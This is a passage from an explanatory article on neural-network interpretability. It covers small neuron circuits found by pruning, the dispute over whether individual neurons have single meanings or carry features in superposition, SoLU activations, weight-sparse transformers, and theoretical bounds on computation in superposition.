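- removing the group's neurons changes the predictions substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7);
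- removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also does so;
- removing all of them except the group changes the predictions little (at most 0.2).

The second test rules out layers that don't matter for the prompt. Without it, almost any group could pass the third.

The table gives some of the groups that passed, with an example of what happened when the researchers removed each one.

| Behaviour | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Top prediction, before → after |
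|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "so that there" | are → is |
| Recognising a plural ending | 9 | 7 | "some NGOs" | are → leaders |
| Copying a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 | "should check the" | Delta → location |
| Multiplication | 42 | 4 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 → 43 |

### Six neurons after "an"

The most closely studied group of neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those prompts ended with "an".

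To check the reverse, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, spread over six layers. Removing those six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six, plus four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in these layers gave a median divergence of 0.053. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

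Removing the six neurons did even more damage than removing all the neurons in those layers except the four that are always on, which gave a median of 3.15. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally counteract them.

The six neurons can also compensate for one another. On 100 prompts, the researchers first reduced the six layers to these neurons and the always-on ones, then removed the six in every possible combination. Removing any single neuron left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. Keeping only the strongest neuron, in layer 14, held the divergence to 0.68, but the other five could replace it.

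Scoring neurons by ablating them one at a time, as Michaud and colleagues did in small networks, would therefore make all six look nearly useless. Other groups are less redundant. In the group that copies names, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model the groups cover

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A single group explained four or more layers on 8.7% of prompts, and twelve or more on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

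As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes and how often each neuron occurred. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, while the real groups covered 9.9%. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together.

Even on a covered prompt, the explanation is partial, because the attention blocks and all the other layers keep working normally and the interventions affect only the last token. A group that explains layers 2 to 5 may depend on a lot of unexplained computation before and after them.

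The other 90% of prompts are not evidence that the model normally uses large numbers of neurons. The search may have missed groups because the data contained too few examples or because the attribution scores were poor. A prompt also goes uncovered if removing a few layers barely changes the prediction, because it then fails the second test.

A language model sorted the groups by what they seemed to do. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42% of groups, and another 20% mostly suppressed particular words. Grammar accounted for only 3% of groups but 15% of the prompts covered by the sorted groups. Shilov and colleagues speculate that dedicating a few neurons to frequent computations that need a precise answer helps a model. Similarly, important features in the toy models were the most likely to get their own neurons.

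At each setting, the search puts a neuron into only one group. Pooling the six settings allows some overlap, but a neuron with several unrelated functions would often still appear in only one group. The groups are therefore poor evidence of whether neurons have single meanings.

### Are neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata, who helped make polysemantic neurons famous, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function. He calls this a working hypothesis. The essay came from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of Shilov's co-authors work.

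He proposes that a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings usually come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also reinterprets the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction.

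Cammarata blames the messy last layer of Inception v1 on the network's architecture. He judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in a network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

His figures for language models are less certain. Activations in a modern MLP block can be positive or negative, so he treats the two signs, or poles, of each neuron separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related ones. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two numbers are not directly comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of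 them. Most of the increase therefore occurred within the same model, so it must come from better tools, different criteria, or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

Related meanings also don't rule out superposition, since features that overlap in a network may well be related. Cammarata contrasts generalisation, which groups similar things, with superposition, which groups unrelated ones. But when Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on pairs of correlated features, it represented six features in two dimensions and put the members of each pair side by side.

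Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks on every forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

The weak activations in this model contribute little to average performance, which partly answers the worry that neurons look more specific at their strongest activations than they are. Most neurons may still be needed, because the deleted set changes from one pass to the next. The result is also consistent with superposition, which works best when few features are present at once.

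Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes" to find out what the neuron does. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge using only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description of the neuron's main mode could pass even if it missed a rare one. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

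Describing neurons by what they do can show what seemingly unrelated inputs have in common. Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited by Shilov and colleagues, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition. The model uses them for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. A list of the texts that activate these neurons would look like a mix of unrelated topics, even though the neurons do the same arithmetic each time.

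*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the prompt is about the evangelist and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

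A neuron always writes along the same vector, multiplied by its activation. If it served two features that needed different outputs, that vector would have to promote both, so each time the neuron fired for one feature, it would also promote the other's output. The low figure suggests that this seldom happens to a noticeable degree, at least for concepts that the researchers' method can detect.

### Twelve features in nine neurons

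Small circuits are nevertheless possible in a layer where every neuron has several meanings. Number nine neurons and arrange them in a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose each feature activates three neurons in a 3×3 grid. Three features correspond to the rows, three to the columns, and six to the diagonals, including those that wrap around the edge: 1-5-9, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7, 1-6-8 and 2-4-9. That makes twelve features in nine dimensions, so the layer is in superposition. Each neuron is activated by four features, and any two features share at most one neuron.

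A later layer can read a feature by adding up its three neurons, subtracting 1, applying a ReLU and dividing by 2. If the feature is the only one present, each of its neurons has value 1 and the reading is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The reading for every other feature is 0, because at most one of its neurons is active.

Suppose the first row stands for "the subject is plural" and a researcher tests the network on sentences where none of the other eleven features occurs. Keeping neurons 1, 2 and 3 preserves the reading exactly, and ablating them removes it. These three neurons, a third of the total, therefore form a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. But neuron 1 also helps represent the features 1-4-7, 1-5-9 and 1-6-8, which might concern dates, French text or computer code.

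When features occur one at a time, only a plural subject activates all three neurons, so the group as a whole is perfectly specific to plural subjects. The finding that 99.7% of the prompts explained by one group end in "an" is therefore evidence about that group as a whole, and its individual neurons could still have other functions.

Like the pentagon, this arrangement depends on features rarely occurring together. If the first two rows are both present, each column has two active neurons and so gives a false reading of 0.5.

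With more neurons, the same design has room for far more features. A layer of 14,336 neurons contains up to about 34 million sets of three in which no two sets share more than one neuron. If each set represented a feature, each neuron would help represent about 7,000 features, so each feature would have to occur extremely rarely. Nobody has shown that Llama does this, but counting the neurons in one circuit can't rule it out.

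Even if each of Llama's roughly 459,000 neurons had exactly one meaning, their output vectors would overlap heavily, because they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Neurons could then be good units for explaining the MLP blocks, but principal components of the residual stream would still mix their outputs. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, listing ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

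### Telling the two cases apart

Removing a circuit and measuring the effect on unrelated text is one way to test whether neurons are the right units. In the grid, deleting neurons 1, 2 and 3 leaves the other two rows intact but halves the readings of the remaining nine features. If the neurons had only one function, deleting them would damage only text that needs that function. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness only on agreement sentences. Shilov and colleagues tested each group only on prompts where at least one member had scored highly, and their coverage figures measure successes but not side effects.

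Comparing circuits for many unrelated tasks would provide another check. Even if each neuron has a single function, some neurons should appear in several circuits, as the addition neurons do for sums and months. Superposition would make neurons recur even in circuits that have no computation in common.

A fair comparison also needs the same activations in a different basis. MLP outputs are an imperfect control because they have fewer coordinates than h as well as a different basis. Researchers could rotate h at random, select the best rotated coordinates with the same attribution method, and count how many they need. If about 200 were still enough, the circuits would be small because the task is narrow. If they needed thousands, that would be good evidence that the neuron axes are special, though the grid would pass this test too.

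The hardest part is deciding when two uses of a neuron count as one. Similarity of meaning depends too much on the observer's judgment, as the argument over "iy" and "do it yourself" shows. A stricter test would be based on what later layers do with the neuron's output. If they treat both inputs alike, the neuron has one function, even if the inputs seem unrelated. If they need other neurons to tell the inputs apart, the neuron is carrying two features, and each can interfere with the other. The tracing by Tigges and colleagues comes closest to this test, but it would have to include rare uses, because rarely active features can share a neuron with little interference.

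Neurons can be useful even while this question is unsettled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected without labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

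## Training models with few weights so that pruning works

Neuron pruning could find a network's features if no two features shared a neuron. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so some researchers have changed the network instead of looking for a better way to interpret it.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

Shortly before the work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP blocks with

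SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax assigns the neurons positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the neurons with the largest inputs. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its weight. A feature that lies on one of four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same length spread evenly over all four, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and loses three quarters of its length. Training therefore favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

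The change alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but a model with it performed only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after the SoLU to rescale each activation vector to a standard size.

The researchers then rated neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. The normalisation step probably contributed to the gain, because a 16-layer model with that step but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions.

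The same normalisation step also lets through features that are spread over many neurons. SoLU shrinks these features, but the normalisation makes them large again if no strong single-neuron feature is present. One researcher checked for this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common among the neuron's weak activations after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but it supports the suspicion that SoLU makes some features clearer and hides others. The researchers also later lost confidence in their ratings, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

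Performance fell when the architecture penalised spread-out features and recovered when added normalisation let those features through again. Elhage and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But they originally added the normalisation to make training easier, so easier training could explain part of the recovery.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they kept started at 100% and usually fell over the first half of training, reaching about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if a later step made it large enough.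 They also restricted activations, typically allowing one in four to be nonzero.

With so few weights, a neuron can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream and write to only a few. Spreading a feature over fifty neurons would take at least fifty incoming weights that the network could use elsewhere. Rotating the residual stream would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero weights, so the restriction also gives the stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer.

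Michaud and colleagues' group penalty also encouraged a network to use few neurons, but they applied it after ordinary training had mixed the skills.

### Pruning to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The parts they could remove, called nodes, were neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream.

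Every node has a mask parameter. If the parameter is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The search adjusts all the parameters together to minimise

task loss + c × (number of working nodes),

where the constant c sets the price of keeping a node. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

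The search evaluates sets of nodes, so it can handle duplicate neurons, unlike scores based on single ablations. Removing both copies increases the task loss, while keeping both makes the circuit larger, and the search penalizes both outcomes. The search found much smaller circuits than a method that kept the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

### How the model closes a string

In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies values mainly from the tokens that match best. It works as follows:

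1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark and write to two coordinates of the residual stream. Coordinate 985 becomes positive for either kind of mark. Coordinate 460 becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses coordinate 985 for its key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses coordinate 460 for its value, so it copies the positive or negative signal to the final token.
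4. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative signal makes it predict a single one.

The head's query appears to be constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training text raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, so they also have connections that this task doesn't need. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

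Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake in the unpruned model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, an attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, but a nested list with two in forty has an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The researchers found that long nested lists did cause this mistake, and that similarly capable dense models, which were trained without the limit on weights, made it too.

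This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error on new inputs. But for their manual analysis they chose three circuits that looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. They also had to simplify the bracket circuit somewhat by hand.

### Circuit size at equal loss

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

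The factor of 16 compares circuits by their number of edges, the main measure of size, so it doesn't mean that dense circuits need 16 times as many neurons. If 20 neurons in a dense model each read from 20 coordinates, they have 400 edges. The same number of nodes in a sparse model would have far fewer, since most of the weights are zero. Part of the difference therefore comes directly from the restriction on weights.

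A more serious objection is that the pruning method produces circuits that don't reflect how the model works. Drori (2026) gives four lines of evidence for this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, though the paper also reproduces the main results on natural-language tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name.

Details of the method make this plausible. Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted each pruned model's output scores before measuring its loss, and they say it is unclear whether this step is justified. A circuit that favours the right answer too weakly could pass after rescaling, even though the missing strength came from nodes outside it. Fixing the removed nodes at their averages is also a lenient test. In a stricter test, each removed node would take values from randomly chosen training examples, and the circuit would have to work despite this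 variation. Early results suggested that the stricter test was much harder to pass.

### Testing one weight at a time

If sparse training separates features, individual weights should have clear roles across all the training text, not only in a chosen task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by setting one weight to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

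A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the change in loss, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25%. They also rejected rules that covered more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
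| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison, because they share an architecture and training data. About 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model still had no reliable rule describing when they matter. Some of these weights may have roles that the test cannot express, since the rules mostly depend on a few neighbouring tokens. The rules also don't describe what a weight computes.

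The gap between the two models could have causes other than superposition. The sparse one has about 2% as many nonzero weights, so each weight tends to have a larger effect on the loss. Removing one weight from a dense model often changes the loss so little that measurement noise can hide the weight's role, even if that role is consistent. The test shows that individual weights are easier to explain after sparse training, but it doesn't measure how much features overlap in the dense model.

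### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from hardware. Graphics processors have special units for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and on Nvidia's H100 these are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose units. The special units are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

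Another approach is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with "bridges". A bridge before each attention or MLP block converts activations between the two models in either direction. Training rewards accurate conversion, as well as correct predictions when a computation begins in one model and ends in the other.

They tested the bridges by editing a single coordinate in the sparse model and transferring the change to the dense one. When they changed the coordinate for quote type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit made it treat "return True" more like "while True", which should be followed by a colon, but the effect was weaker.

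The edits reveal directions that influence the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model computes with the same circuit as the sparse one. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the coordinates of the sparse model's residual stream. Like any learned dictionary, it could find useful directions that are not the dense model's own features.

### The price of a neuron for every feature

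A network in which every feature has its own neuron needs at least as many neurons as features. Superposition can reduce this number, and the size of the reduction depends on whether the network only has to store features or must also compute new ones from them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied computation with on/off features. Each of the d output features is the AND of two input features, so it is present only if both inputs are.

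Their lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. Suppose there are a million input features, which form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and a million outputs, each of which uses a different pair. Specifying each output's pair takes about 39 million bits. If one architecture can perform any such task with the right parameters, those parameters must contain at least that much information for almost all of the tasks. At eight bits per parameter, this takes 4.9 million parameters, enough to fill a square matrix about 2,200 neurons wide.

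In general, the parameters need on the order of d log d bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers, square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per parameter, its width must be at least of order √(d log d). Allowing errors on some inputs doesn't remove the bound, but it makes the proof harder. For the same reason, no pruning method can shrink a network below this size if it must still be able to compute every task in the family.

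Adler and Shavit also constructed a network with a width of order √d · log d that gives the correct answer whenever only a few inputs are present. The table compares the growth rates using base-2 logarithms and setting constant factors to 1, so the actual widths could be quite different.

| Task and arrangement | Width grows as | Example with d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, one neuron per output feature | d | 1,000,000 |
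| Computing, constructed network | √d · log d | 20,000 |
| Computing, lower bound | √(d log d) | 4,500 |
| Storing features only | log d | 20 |

In the simplest version of the construction, each output has two inputs and a small random set of neurons. Each input, when present, sends 1 to every neuron in the set. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it gives 1 if both inputs are present and 0 if only one is. Overlaps between sets cause false readings, which the network removes by averaging over each set and applying a threshold.

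With the table's numbers, each output uses about 20 of the 20,000 neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 1,000 outputs. Deleting one neuron would slightly weaken about 1,000 features and remove none of them. Neuron pruning therefore couldn't isolate a feature in this network, even though the network computes every output correctly.

Such savings depend on features being very sparse. If v input features can be present at once, the construction's width includes a factor of v·2ᵛ, which is 64 for four features and about 10,000 for ten. This construction therefore loses its advantage quickly as v grows, though another might do better. Shi and colleagues likewise claim a gap between storing and computing only for particular families of sparse on/off tasks. The bounds don't show how many features a trained language model computes.

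A network with one neuron per feature can compute the AND of a and b with a single neuron, as ReLU(a + b − 1), so a million outputs need only two million nonzero weights. Recording which input each weight comes from takes about 20 bits, or 40 million bits in total, close to the minimum of 39 million needed to specify every output's pair of inputs. But a million-by-million weight matrix has 10¹² entries, 2,500 times as many as a 20,000-by-20,000 one, and hardware built for dense matrices has to process all of them, including the zeros.

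Weight-sparse training also uses extra width to separate concepts. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. When they removed more weights at a fixed width, circuits became smaller but predictions got worse. Even in the wider models, circuits for more complex tasks often still spread concepts over several nodes that also had other functions.

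### Was overlap the obstacle?

Pruning can isolate features when training has kept them apart, as we would expect if overlap between features were the main obstacle in dense models. But limiting the number of weights also discourages duplicate copies of the same signal and features that don't align with individual neurons. Either can make pruning fail even without superposition. Sparse and dense models differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

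Some of Michaud and colleagues' parity networks mixed their two families of tasks even though they had enough capacity to keep them separate. Pruning doesn't always need specially trained models. For example, Arora and colleagues found a small circuit of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.
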